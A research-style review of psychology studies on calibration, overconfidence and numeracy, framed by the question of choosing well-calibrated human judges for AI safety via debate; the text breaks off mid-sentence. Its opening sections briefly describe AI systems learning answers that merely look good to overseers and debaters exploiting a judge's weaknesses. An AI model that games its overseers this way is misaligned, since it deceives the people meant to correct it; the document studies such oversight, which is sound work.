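# Which People Give Well-Calibrated Probabilities: Numeracy, Thinking Style, Intelligence and Track Record as Predictors

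## What calibration is and why debate judges might be selected for it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person gives to claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. Of all the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% are true. Some people are better calibrated than others, and psychologists have spent decades measuring the differences and studying whether numeracy, thinking style, intelligence and track record predict them. This research has recently become relevant to AI safety, because some researchers want people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by judging debates between those systems. In some versions of this plan, probabilities help decide who wins, so the judges may need to be unusually well calibrated. It is not clear that anyone knows how to find such judges.

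### Calibration, accuracy and confidence

*Calibration of Probabilities*, an early review of the research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), treated calibration as a property of a person's judgments taken together, not of any single judgment. Someone who gives a claim a 70% probability has made no error if it turns out false, since 30% of such claims should be false. But if the same person gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated claims and only 25 are true, that person is badly calibrated.

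To check a person's calibration, a researcher groups many of their probabilities into ranges (such as 60% to 69%), works out what share of the claims in each group was true, and plots that share against the stated probability. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence, at least when people first choose an answer and then say how sure they are of it. People can be well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that US Weather Bureau forecasts of rain for the period just ahead, made in 1967 and 1968, differed from the observed frequencies by only 3 percentage points on average.

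The overconfidence score is a cruder summary. It is a person's mean stated confidence minus the share of their answers that were right. If someone says 90% to each of 100 claims and 70 of them are true, their score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The score can mislead because a person who is too sure on some questions and too unsure on others may score near zero without being well calibrated on either.

Accuracy, as distinct from calibration, is how close a person's probabilities are overall to what happened. Researchers usually measure it with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and in the version described in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, the scale runs from 0 to 1. The person who said 90% throughout has a squared gap of 0.01 on each of the 70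 true claims and 0.81 on each of the 30 false ones, which averages to 0.25. Someone who said 50% for every claim would get the same score. The person could have scored 0.21 by saying 70% throughout, without knowing any more about the subject.

(Some researchers add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so that a yes-or-no question counts twice and the scale runs from 0 to 2. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, used that version. On it, 0.25 becomes 0.50.)

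The Brier score breaks into three parts. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, gave the formula on the 0 to 1 scale, following the meteorologist Allan Murphy. In words:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of claims that are true, so here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each probability the person used and the share of claims that were true when they used it. For the person who always said 90%, that is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Discrimination measures how far the person's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. It is the average squared gap between the share of claims true at each stated probability and the share true overall, so it is zero for someone who gives every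 claim the same probability.

Four imaginary people facing the same 100 claims, 70 of them true, show how the parts come apart.

| What the person states | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every claim | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 claims (54 true), 40% on the other 40 (16 true) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 60% on every true claim, 40% on every false one | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

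The person in the second row gives every claim the same probability, the base rate, which is the overall share of claims that are true. This makes them perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities don't help anyone decide which claims to believe. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that people in calibration training might discover this strategy, which gives "excellent calibration but no information".

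The people in the last two rows are almost equally accurate, but one is perfectly calibrated and sorts the claims only moderately well, while the other never confuses a true claim with a false one and is wildly underconfident. These rows are the more troubling ones for anyone reading the research, because Brier scores alone would not show which person was which. Discrimination and calibration can also change separately in real people. When Baranski and Petrusic told people after every trial of a hard visual task whether they had been right, discrimination improved but calibration did not.

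Knowing more doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put 500 two-choice questions about populations, distances and dates to eight people who had worked on calibration research and twelve untrained people. The experts got 75% right and the untrained people 68%, but a direct measure of calibration did not distinguish the two groups. The untrained people were overconfident, with a mean overconfidence score of 0.057. The experts were underconfident, with a score of −0.068, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence. A third group, 15 people with earlier calibration training, was the best calibrated but got the fewest questions right (67%).

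Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were rightly wary of their own ranking. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and even among the untrained people, ten of the twelve were underconfident on the easier half of the test. The trained group may have looked better calibrated only because the test's difficulty happened to suit them. So "better calibrated" means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

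Calibration is also different from general self-confidence. Burns, Burns and Ward (2016), in *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?*, gave 244 younger and older adults a questionnaire about their general self-confidence and also asked them, after each item of a reasoning or vocabulary test, how sure they were of their answer. The two measures were modestly correlated but reflected different traits. The questionnaire scores were more closely related to personality, especially emotional stability, while the item-by-item ratings were more closely related to ability. Even the item-by-item ratings measure only confidence. Overconfidence is the average rating minus the share of answers that were right, so a trait can go with less overconfidence either because people with it give lower ratings or because they get more answers right.

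Measuring one person's calibration also takes many questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a fairly miscalibrated person, who says 20% when 35% would be right and 80% when 70% would be right. On a 100-item test, this person's chance of looking perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half.

### Debate between AI systems

Developers train many AI systems partly by having people compare answers, so that the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a system has much more knowledge than these people, it may learn to give answers that merely look good to them.

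One proposed remedy is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*. In the basic game, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters learn only to win, so nothing rewards them for truth except the judge's verdict. The hope rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, even when the judge knows far less than either debater. The paper leaves open, as an empirical question, whether the claim holds in any given setting.

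In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) illustrated the game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so Bali wins. The judge did not have to compare the two places in every respect. If both debaters are good at picking their strongest arguments, the one line of argument they followed is evidence about how the others would have gone.

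In a longer debate, a debater defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, the opponent attacks one that looks weak, and the process repeats until what remains is small enough for the judge to check. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, compared this narrowing to schemes in which people divide a hard task into pieces each can manage. Irving and Askell had built a toy version of such a debate, in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and the single pixel each may reveal at the end. In informal play the honest side usually won, by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could expose the lie.

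Outside toy cases, few debates end in a claim as easy to check as a single pixel. The smallest subclaim may be something like "this study's sample was large enough", which a careful judge can be only fairly sure of. Probabilistic debate is attractive because it lets the probabilities attached to such subclaims help decide who wins. The result then depends on how well calibrated the judge is. Suppose a conclusion needs five independent subclaims to be true, and the judge gives each of them 90%. Multiplying these gives the conclusion a 59% chance. If only 70% of the subclaims that this judge rates at 90% are true, the right figure is 17%. Real protocols may combine the numbers differently, but modest overconfidence on each step can still produce a large error at the end. A judge who always states the base rate fails in another way, because no argument changes the number and the honest debater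 gains nothing by being right.

### The proposal to look for superjudges

Irving and Askell thought that research on debate focused too much on the machines and too little on the judge. They conjectured that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments they could never have produced and drop a bias once someone points it out, so debate lets them judge better than they could alone. If a judge is weak and accepts any argument that fits their prejudices, the debaters learn to make those arguments. There would then be a threshold of judge ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm.

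They called this only an intuition. The region between helping and harming might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They did not know whether ordinary people are above or below the threshold.

Some recent results bear on this, but none settles it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' verdicts were correct 41% of the time before the debate and 58% after it, while weaker AI judges did not improve. That fits a threshold, but the conjecture predicts that debate harms judges below it, and these judges only failed to improve. The main result also measures accuracy, not calibration. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often, which is a sign of discrimination. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026),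 by contrast, debate could help even weak AI judges. The same paper cites work by Engels and colleagues in which oversight by debate succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. If so, the threshold may rise with the strength of the debaters.

If ability matters this much, one response is to select judges for it. Irving and Askell took their model from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had found amateurs who predicted world events much better than their peers and continued to do so for years. It called them superforecasters, and they made up roughly the top 2% of its participants in a given year. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could "find, train, or assemble" superjudges, people with whom debate would reliably reward the truth. Finding superjudges would involve screening, which means admitting people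 to the task according to a test score or a track record.

The analogy between forecasting and judging a debate is appealing but incomplete, because debaters in training adapt to the judge, while world events don't adapt to the forecaster. Irving and Askell stressed that once the judge is fixed, the debaters may learn to exploit that judge's particular weaknesses. A person could be excellent at forecasting questions that nobody chose with them in mind and still be easy to mislead in a debate.

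Two of the questions they put to social scientists matter most for screening. The first is whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones. They suggested comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time to think, or of known experts. Ideally, a filter for good judges would need no independent source of truth, because debate is meant for questions that lack one. Testing the filter does need one, so the experiments have to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. They also warned that a filter could bias the choice of judges.

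It also matters whether the ability carries across subjects. If a good judge of debates about physics is no better than average on law, there is little reason to trust them on the unfamiliar arguments of a very capable AI system. Irving and Askell distinguished skill at judging from knowledge of the subject. Expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but skill at weighing arguments might. An older finding on calibration is at least compatible with this distinction. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on general-knowledge questions when they answered the same share of each correctly.

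The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took up Irving and Askell's questions in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. Irving and Askell had not singled out calibration as the mark of a superjudge, but AISI came closer by asking whether training would go better if it gave less weight to the judgments of less calibrated people. Such weighting is milder than screening, but it also requires some way of knowing in advance who is well calibrated.

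So we need to know whether numeracy, thinking style, intelligence or track record predicts who gives well-calibrated probabilities, and whether people chosen that way would judge AI debates well enough for their probabilities on subclaims to decide the debates. Most of the studies on the first question report accuracy, and much of the evidence was not collected with calibration in mind. The US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, in which the Good Judgment Project competed, ranked entrants by average Brier score. Merkle and Hartman explained that the usual way of splitting that score into calibration and other components did not fit questions that varied so much in subject, length and number of possible answers. A trait associated with better Brier scores may be associated with better calibration, or only with knowing more about the questions.

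## Whether good calibration is a lasting trait of a person

Choosing judges for their calibration makes sense only if people who are well calibrated on one set of questions are also well calibrated on others and at other times. Psychologists disagree about how far this is true. There is good evidence that confidence is stable, so people who give high confidence ratings on one test tend to do so on the next. Calibration, which depends on how well confidence matches knowledge, is less stable.

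### Three kinds of overconfidence

Some of the disagreement arises because "overconfidence" can mean at least three things. Someone who thinks they got five answers right when they got three has overestimated their score. Someone who believes they are in the top tenth of the class when they are in the bottom tenth has overplaced themselves. The third kind, overprecision, is being too sure that a belief is correct. Researchers often measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a particular number, such as the length of the Nile. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reported that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

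The overconfidence score used in calibration research doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Someone who gives 80% to each of ten answers has in effect predicted a score of eight. If they get six right, they have both overestimated their score and been too sure of their individual answers. Overplacement matters least here, since a person can be wrong about their rank and still give good probabilities.

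The three kinds of overconfidence don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves below others. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024) cites earlier work in which the correlations between the three kinds ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. In the paper's own data, from about 240 people, overestimation and overplacement correlated at 0.79 on a numeracy test and at 0.84 on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and reject an intuitive wrong answer. The correlations were only 0.30 and 0.32 when overestimation was taken from one test and overplacement from the other. The same-test correlations are probably higher partly because both measures normally subtract the person's actual score, so anyone who does badly on a test will tend to look overconfident in both ways.

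### The same people on other days and other subjects

Jonsson and Allwood (2003), in *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time*, gave 79 Swedish 18-year-olds two tests on three occasions, two weeks apart. The tests, one of vocabulary and one of logical and spatial reasoning, came from the Swedish university entrance examination and had new questions each time. After answering each five-option question, the students said how sure they were, from 20% (a guess) to 100%. The correlations were as follows.

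| Measure | Vocabulary, between occasions | Reasoning, between occasions | Vocabulary with reasoning, occasions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Share of answers right | 0.68 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.23 to 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Miscalibration | 0.37 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination | 0.34 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.37 |

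Confidence was the most stable of these measures from one occasion to the next, and miscalibration and discrimination were much less stable. The figures in the last column are fairly high partly because pooling the occasions gave each student 90 vocabulary questions and 60 reasoning questions, and luck affects scores less on a longer test.

These correlations concern only the students' ranking, and average overconfidence differed a good deal between the tests. The mean overconfidence score was −0.017 on vocabulary, which is almost no bias, and 0.117 on reasoning. The students got slightly fewer reasoning questions right (44%, against 49% for vocabulary) but were more confident of their answers (56% against 47%). Jonsson and Allwood suspected that working towards an answer in several steps makes people surer of it, because they gather more information in its favour. So a vocabulary test might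 find the better-calibrated students, but it would not show whether their probabilities were good enough on reasoning questions.

Other studies of stability across subjects, several of them reviewed in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025), found correlations from near zero to about 0.5. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reported correlations of around 0.5 between people's overestimation on different tests, including one on life expectancy in various countries. West and Stanovich compared general knowledge with sliding pennies into a target and found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.24. For calibration specifically, *Good judgment* (Yagudin, Grilo and Leech, 2023), a review of non-IQ tests, gave a correlation of about 0.39 between people's calibration inside and outside their specialism.

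The direction of a person's bias also seems to be more stable than their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Stankov and Crawford, cited by Jonsson and Allwood, tested people twice, a week apart, and found that of four measures, only the overconfidence score was satisfactorily reliable across the six tests. Buratti, Allwood and Johansson, in *Stability in the metamemory realism of eyewitness confidence judgments*, likewise found that eyewitnesses' overconfidence and calibration were stable over time, but that the gap between their confidence in right answers and in wrong ones was somewhat unstable.

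Li and colleagues then ran their own studies and came to a more sceptical view. They had 381 baseball fans predict the winners of ten games, solve ten visual puzzles and guess ten people's weights from photographs. After each task, the fans estimated their own score and the average score of the others. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. Ten months later, 138 of the fans did the tasks again. The correlations between their first and second results ranged from 0.17 to 0.46 across the measures of overconfidence, compared with 0.71 for a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly).

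Measurement partly explains these low figures. A single estimate of one's score out of ten is a crude measure of confidence, and the fans predicted the baseball games no better than chance, so their actual scores on that task were mostly luck.

Overprecision looked far more stable, with an average correlation of 0.68 between tasks. But Li and colleagues measured it in an unusual way, by asking each person to spread 100% over the scores that other participants might have got and comparing the width of that spread with the real one. Most people spread their percentages too widely. The real spread is the same for everybody, so the correlation shows only that some people habitually spread their percentages more widely than others, not that good calibration is stable.

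How people were asked also mattered. Li and colleagues asked 242 people how sure they were of their own score on a picture-guessing task, using a rating scale, a bet of real money, a 90% range and a spread of percentages. Answers across these formats correlated at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.46 for simulated people with consistent beliefs and similarly noisy answers. Among 163 basketball fans predicting a championship game, the average correlation was 0.20. Anyone screening judges for calibration would therefore be wise to test them in the format they will use later, such as putting probabilities on claims.

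### Hard questions and missing knowledge

In the hard-easy effect, the same person looks overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. Suppose someone's mean confidence is 75% on an easy test, where they get 85% right, and 70% on a hard one, where they get 55% right. Their overconfidence score is −0.10 on the easy test and 0.15 on the hard one. Their confidence was only 5 percentage points lower on the hard test, while their accuracy was 30 points lower.

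Random error in confidence ratings tends to make people look underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones, even if nobody is biased. On a two-choice question, ratings run from 50% to 100%. Someone who knows the answer should say 100%, so error can only lower the rating, while someone who is guessing should say 50%, so error can only raise it. People know more of the answers on an easy test and guess more often on a hard one. Klayman and colleagues warned that some common analyses mix up real psychological effects with statistical ones that are inevitable when judgments are imperfect.

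Giving all candidates equally hard questions makes the comparison fairer, but the person who is best calibrated on that test may not be the best calibrated on a harder one.

Lack of knowledge can also raise a person's overconfidence score. Suppose two people both have a mean confidence of 75%, but one gets 80% of the answers right and the other 60%. Their overconfidence scores are −0.05 and 0.15, and the whole difference comes from what they know. The second person is too sure on this test, and a better-calibrated person would have noticed how little they knew. But the score is no reason to think this person generally tends to be surer than other people.

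Differences in knowledge can also make overconfidence look more like a trait than it is. Jonsson and Allwood's students had overconfidence scores that correlated at 0.66 across the two tests, while their shares of right answers correlated at 0.56. If all the students had given identical confidence ratings, their overconfidence scores would still have correlated at 0.56, because only their shares of right answers would have varied. Much of the 0.66 correlation could therefore reflect stable differences in ability rather than a stable tendency to be too sure.

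### Confidence when everyone is guessing

Binnendyk and Pennycook tried to avoid this problem by using a task that nobody has reason to think they are good at. People saw ten distorted images, each for a fraction of a second, and chose between two descriptions of each, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. They then estimated how many they had got right beyond chance. They averaged about 5.9 out of 10, slightly better than chance, but people who thought they had done well had not done better than the rest.

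In two studies, about 250 and 240 people did the task twice, 15 days apart, with different images. Their actual scores on the two occasions were almost uncorrelated (0.05 and 0.01), but their estimates of those scores correlated at 0.54 and 0.53. The second group also rated their confidence after every image, and their average ratings correlated at 0.77. Ordinary overconfidence scores were less stable, correlating at 0.42 and 0.36 on the cognitive reflection test and at 0.37 and 0.18 on the numeracy test.

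Researchers on both sides of the dispute then worked together on *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* (Binnendyk, Li and colleagues, 2024). They agreed on the decisive tests before collecting data, then gave 942 American adults several new tasks on which performance was close to random. Confidence on one task was robustly related to confidence on the others, and they concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li and colleagues later cautioned that asking about confidence in the same way on every task can inflate such correlations.

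The most recent work gives more support to the idea of a trait. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) accepted that single measures tend to correlate only modestly. But when they analysed many measures together, they found a "core overconfidence" that the three kinds share and that is stable over both short and long periods. It also appeared on sets of tasks where accuracy on one was only weakly related to accuracy on another. The origins of the differences are less clear. In *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, a study of 1,120 twins, Tymula (2025) estimated that genes account for about 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% of that in overplacement. The study attributed most of the rest to influences particular to each twin, but such estimates usually count measurement error among those influences, so noisy tests would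 produce the same pattern.

I think some people are generally more confident than others with no better reason to be. But good calibration requires confidence to be low when a person is guessing and high when they know, and the distorted images test only the first of these. Someone who reports low confidence in everything would do very well on them but be badly underconfident about claims they understood. A task like this might therefore help to exclude habitually overconfident judges, but it can't identify well-calibrated ones.

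### How unreliable tests weaken correlations

Measurement error makes any relationship between two scores look weaker than it is. The size of the effect depends on the reliability of each score, which is the share of the variation in it that reflects real differences between people:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

The criterion is what the test is meant to predict, such as a judge's calibration on later questions. If the true correlation is 0.40, the test's reliability is 0.24 and the criterion's reliability is 0.80, the observed correlation will be 0.40 × √(0.24 × 0.80), or about 0.18. Although 0.24 is a low reliability, it lies between the two retest correlations that Binnendyk and Pennycook found for overconfidence on the numeracy test.

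Researchers can also rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. In one of Binnendyk and Pennycook's studies, overconfidence on the numeracy test correlated at 0.32 with overconfidence on the cognitive reflection test. The reliabilities were 0.52 and 0.70, so the corrected correlation is 0.32 / √(0.52 × 0.70), or 0.53. The two scores are more closely related than the raw correlation indicates, but they still don't measure a single trait.

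The corrected figure is the right one for deciding whether two traits are related. Someone choosing judges has to use the scores people actually get, so they need the observed figure unless they can improve the test, usually by lengthening it. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard one for test length, raising a reliability of 0.24 to 0.80 takes about 13 times as many comparable questions. This would raise the observed correlation in the example above from 0.18 to 0.32. A longer test won't help, though, if people's calibration really changes from month to month.

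### Whether good forecasters are good at other judgments

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether superforecasters, who had earned that status through unusually accurate forecasts as measured by Brier scores, also did better on laboratory tasks unlike forecasting. None of these tasks measured calibration, so the study is about whether accurate forecasters have other skills that one might expect of a good judge.

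Mellers and colleagues ran two online surveys, six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates, and some of the forecasters took both. The regular forecasters came from the same tournaments as the superforecasters but had been less accurate. They had also worked alone and without training in probability, while the superforecasters worked in teams.

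In one task, people read statements that paired a probability phrase with an event, for instance that China was "likely" to take over a certain shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014, and gave the best, lowest and highest plausible number for the phrase. A consistent person should mean about the same by "likely" whatever the event, and the superforecasters had no advantage in this. They did give narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. Mellers and colleagues counted this as greater consistency, but narrower ranges are not clearly better, since ranges that are too narrow are a standard sign of overprecision. The superforecasters also put more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Mellers and colleagues called this discrimination, but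 it is unrelated to telling true claims from false ones.

The first survey also had three problems about choosing evidence, and the results were mixed.

| Correct choice | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the two records that together show which of two teams sent a message | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Pick the more informative medical test over the one likelier to confirm the favoured diagnosis | 77% | 63% | 54% |
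| Decline a medical test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

On the first problem, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Superforecasters beat both other groups on the second problem, but on the third they clearly beat only the undergraduates.

The superforecasters' advantage was largest in the second survey, on five problems that require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In one problem, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Among the superforecasters, 40% got this right, compared with 18% of the regular forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters also did better on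 the other four problems, but when they got one wrong, they were usually as far off as everyone else. More of them knew or applied the rule, but there is little sign that those who didn't use it guessed better than people in the other groups.

Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's results into a single score. The correlation between this score and being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for the unreliability of the combined score raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84. They suggested that good judgment may be more of a single thing than researchers had supposed. The separate skills were only loosely related, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.39.

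The large corrected figures would be a poor guide for screening applicants. They apply to a perfectly reliable test, but the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51, judging by the size of the correction. Superforecasters also made up half of the first survey, though they were only about 2% of the tournament's participants, and the study compared them partly with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience and were on average 17 years younger than the forecasters. Comparing such different groups makes the relationship look stronger than it would among ordinary applicants, most of whom are neither superforecasters nor novices.

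## Numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and work with numbers, proportions and probabilities. People probably give better probabilities if they understand what probabilities are. Superforecasters had their largest advantage on problems that require Bayes' rule, and numeracy tests contain similar problems. Numeracy would also be convenient to screen for, because a test can take less than three minutes and every answer is either right or wrong. But most studies of numeracy measure whether people solve problems correctly or make sensible choices, and few measure whether they are well calibrated.

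### What numeracy tests measure

Objective numeracy is what people can actually do with numbers. The Berlin Numeracy Test, which Cokely and colleagues designed for educated adults, measures it with four questions. One describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. Of the singers, 100 are men, and of the other 500 people, 300 are men. Test-takers have to find the chance that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir. The town has 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 100/400, or 25%. The hard part is choosing the right denominator. Someone who divides by the 500 singers gets 20%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen singer is a man.

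Another question is a Bayes problem about a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. Of the red ones, 20% are poisonous, compared with 5% of the rest. Poisonous red mushrooms make up 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the total, and poisonous mushrooms of other colours 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. So a poisonous mushroom has a 50% chance of being red.

Subjective numeracy is how good people think they are with numbers. Researchers measure it by asking people, for example, how good they are at working with percentages. They sometimes use these questions instead of an objective test because people find them less stressful, but they are a poor substitute. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* (Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero, 2014) cites a study in which 70% of people considered themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of them answered three basic questions correctly. *Despite high objective numeracy,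 lower numeric confidence relates to worse financial and medical outcomes* (Peters, Tompkins and colleagues, 2019) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 between subjective and objective numeracy.

Peters and colleagues studied people whose ability and confidence didn't match. They used data on 4,572 Americans to predict what share of a list of good financial outcomes a person would report. Among people with high confidence in their number skills, the prediction rose from 77.6% at the lowest objective score to 82.2% at the highest. Among people with low confidence, greater ability brought no benefit. The pattern was similar in patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease. The predicted chance of high disease activity was 7% for patients who were both able and confident, 31% for those who were able but unconfident, and 44% for those who were confident but not able. (It was 21% for those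 who were neither, and the differences between confident and unconfident patients of equal ability were not statistically significant at either extreme.)

Peters and colleagues suggested that people who are confident with numbers persist with numerical tasks, which helps them if they have the skills and leads to unnoticed mistakes if they don't. These results are correlations and don't concern calibration. But someone who is bad with numbers and confident about them would be a risky judge, and they would score highly on a questionnaire on subjective numeracy.

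Education is a poor substitute for a numeracy test. Ghazal and colleagues tested 3,990 readers of a Dutch newspaper, 72% of whom had a degree, and found a correlation of only 0.21 between education and scores on the Berlin test. The correlation would probably be higher in a group with more varied schooling, but among graduates a further degree is a weak guide to numeracy.

### Numeracy and calibration

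The most direct evidence on calibration comes from Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*. They wrote to 2,000 randomly chosen residents of Uppsala, Sweden, and 213 took part. Participants judged whether each of 100 geographical statements was true (for example, that France has a larger area than Costa Rica) and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The researchers drew the statements at random from a database of countries, because hand-picked questions tend to be tricky and can make people look more overconfident than they are. The numeracy score combined the Berlin test, another objective test and a subjective questionnaire, each of which gave similar results on its own.

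The participants got 67% of the answers right and had a mean overconfidence score of only 0.03. The less numerate half were overconfident, while the more numerate half had scores close to zero.

To test whether this difference arose only because numerate people know more geography, Winman and colleagues controlled for the share of answers each person got right, along with age, gender and scores on a test of fluid intelligence. Numeracy still predicted all three outcome measures.

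| Measure | Standardised coefficient for numeracy |
|---|---|
| Miscalibration | −0.26 |
| Overconfidence score | −0.21 |
| Discrimination | 0.17 |

The coefficient of −0.21 means that if two people are otherwise alike but one is a standard deviation more numerate, that person's overconfidence score will be about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Since the comparison is between people who got equally many answers right, the more numerate people must have been less confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

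Numeracy therefore predicts both knowledge and calibration, but its relationship with calibration is modest. Judging by the reported statistics, adding numeracy and a test of number sense to the other factors explained only about 5% more of the variation in miscalibration, and number sense contributed almost none of that. Judges chosen by numeracy alone would still differ a great deal in calibration.

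The result also comes from one moderately difficult test on one subject, and it depended on how people expressed their confidence. When Winman and colleagues asked participants how many of their 100 answers were right, the average guess was 51, while the true figure was 67. Numeracy did not reliably affect this underestimation or how people ranked themselves against others. The benefit appeared only when people rated their confidence in each claim separately, but a judge of subclaims would have to give that kind of rating.

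### How numeracy might improve calibration

One explanation is that less numerate people have a distorted sense of the probability scale. The difference between 99% and 100% feels bigger to most people than the difference between 50% and 51%. Winman and colleagues modelled this with a formula that can be written as follows:

felt size of p = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If k is 1, every probability feels as big as it is. If k is 0.5, 90% feels like 75% and 60% feels like 55%. Suppose a person with k = 0.5 is right 75% of the time when they feel a particular level of certainty. They report that feeling as 90%, because 90% feels like 75% to them. They are overconfident by 15 percentage points, even though their feelings are a good guide to how often they are right.

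The calibration curves in the Swedish study partly fit this account. They were flatter and more curved among less numerate people, although the difference in curvature was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Winman and colleagues had expected the distortion to come from the innate sense of quantity that people use to compare groups of objects without counting. They tested it by flashing blue and yellow dots for a fifth of a second and asking which colour was more numerous. People who did well at this were not better calibrated, so if a distorted scale explains the curves, learned skill with exact numbers is probably what corrects it. But the researchers did not measure how participants perceived the probability scale. Less numerate people may instead give more erratic ratings, which would also flatten their curves.

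A second possibility is that numerate people make better use of base rates and denominators. Ghazal and colleagues tested this with a fictional trial of a heart drug. Of 800 people who did not take the drug, 80 died, and of 100 who took it, 16 died. The death rate was therefore 10% without the drug and 16% with it, but someone who compared only the numbers of deaths could think the drug worked. Among the newspaper readers, 74% correctly gave the drug the lowest possible rating for helpfulness. Higher scores on the Berlin test predicted more accurate ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19 after allowing for age, gender and education. The coefficient was 0.17 in a second sample, made up of 1,418 participants in a Dutch numeracy survey.

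This evidence concerns accuracy on one problem, so it only indirectly supports a link to calibration. People who overlook a denominator usually don't know they have, and will probably be as confident in the wrong answer as they would be in a right one. People who notice denominators would avoid some of these confident errors.

Numerate people may also keep related probabilities more consistent. For example, the chance that someone will steal from you in the next five years can't be lower than the chance that it will happen in the next year. In *The Relationship between Personality, Numeracy Abilities and Managerial Decision-Making*, Ścibirowski (2025) found that among 80 managers on executive MBA courses in Poland, those with higher scores on the Berlin test answered questions of this kind more consistently. The questions came from a test battery that also measures overconfidence, but he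 did not use that part.

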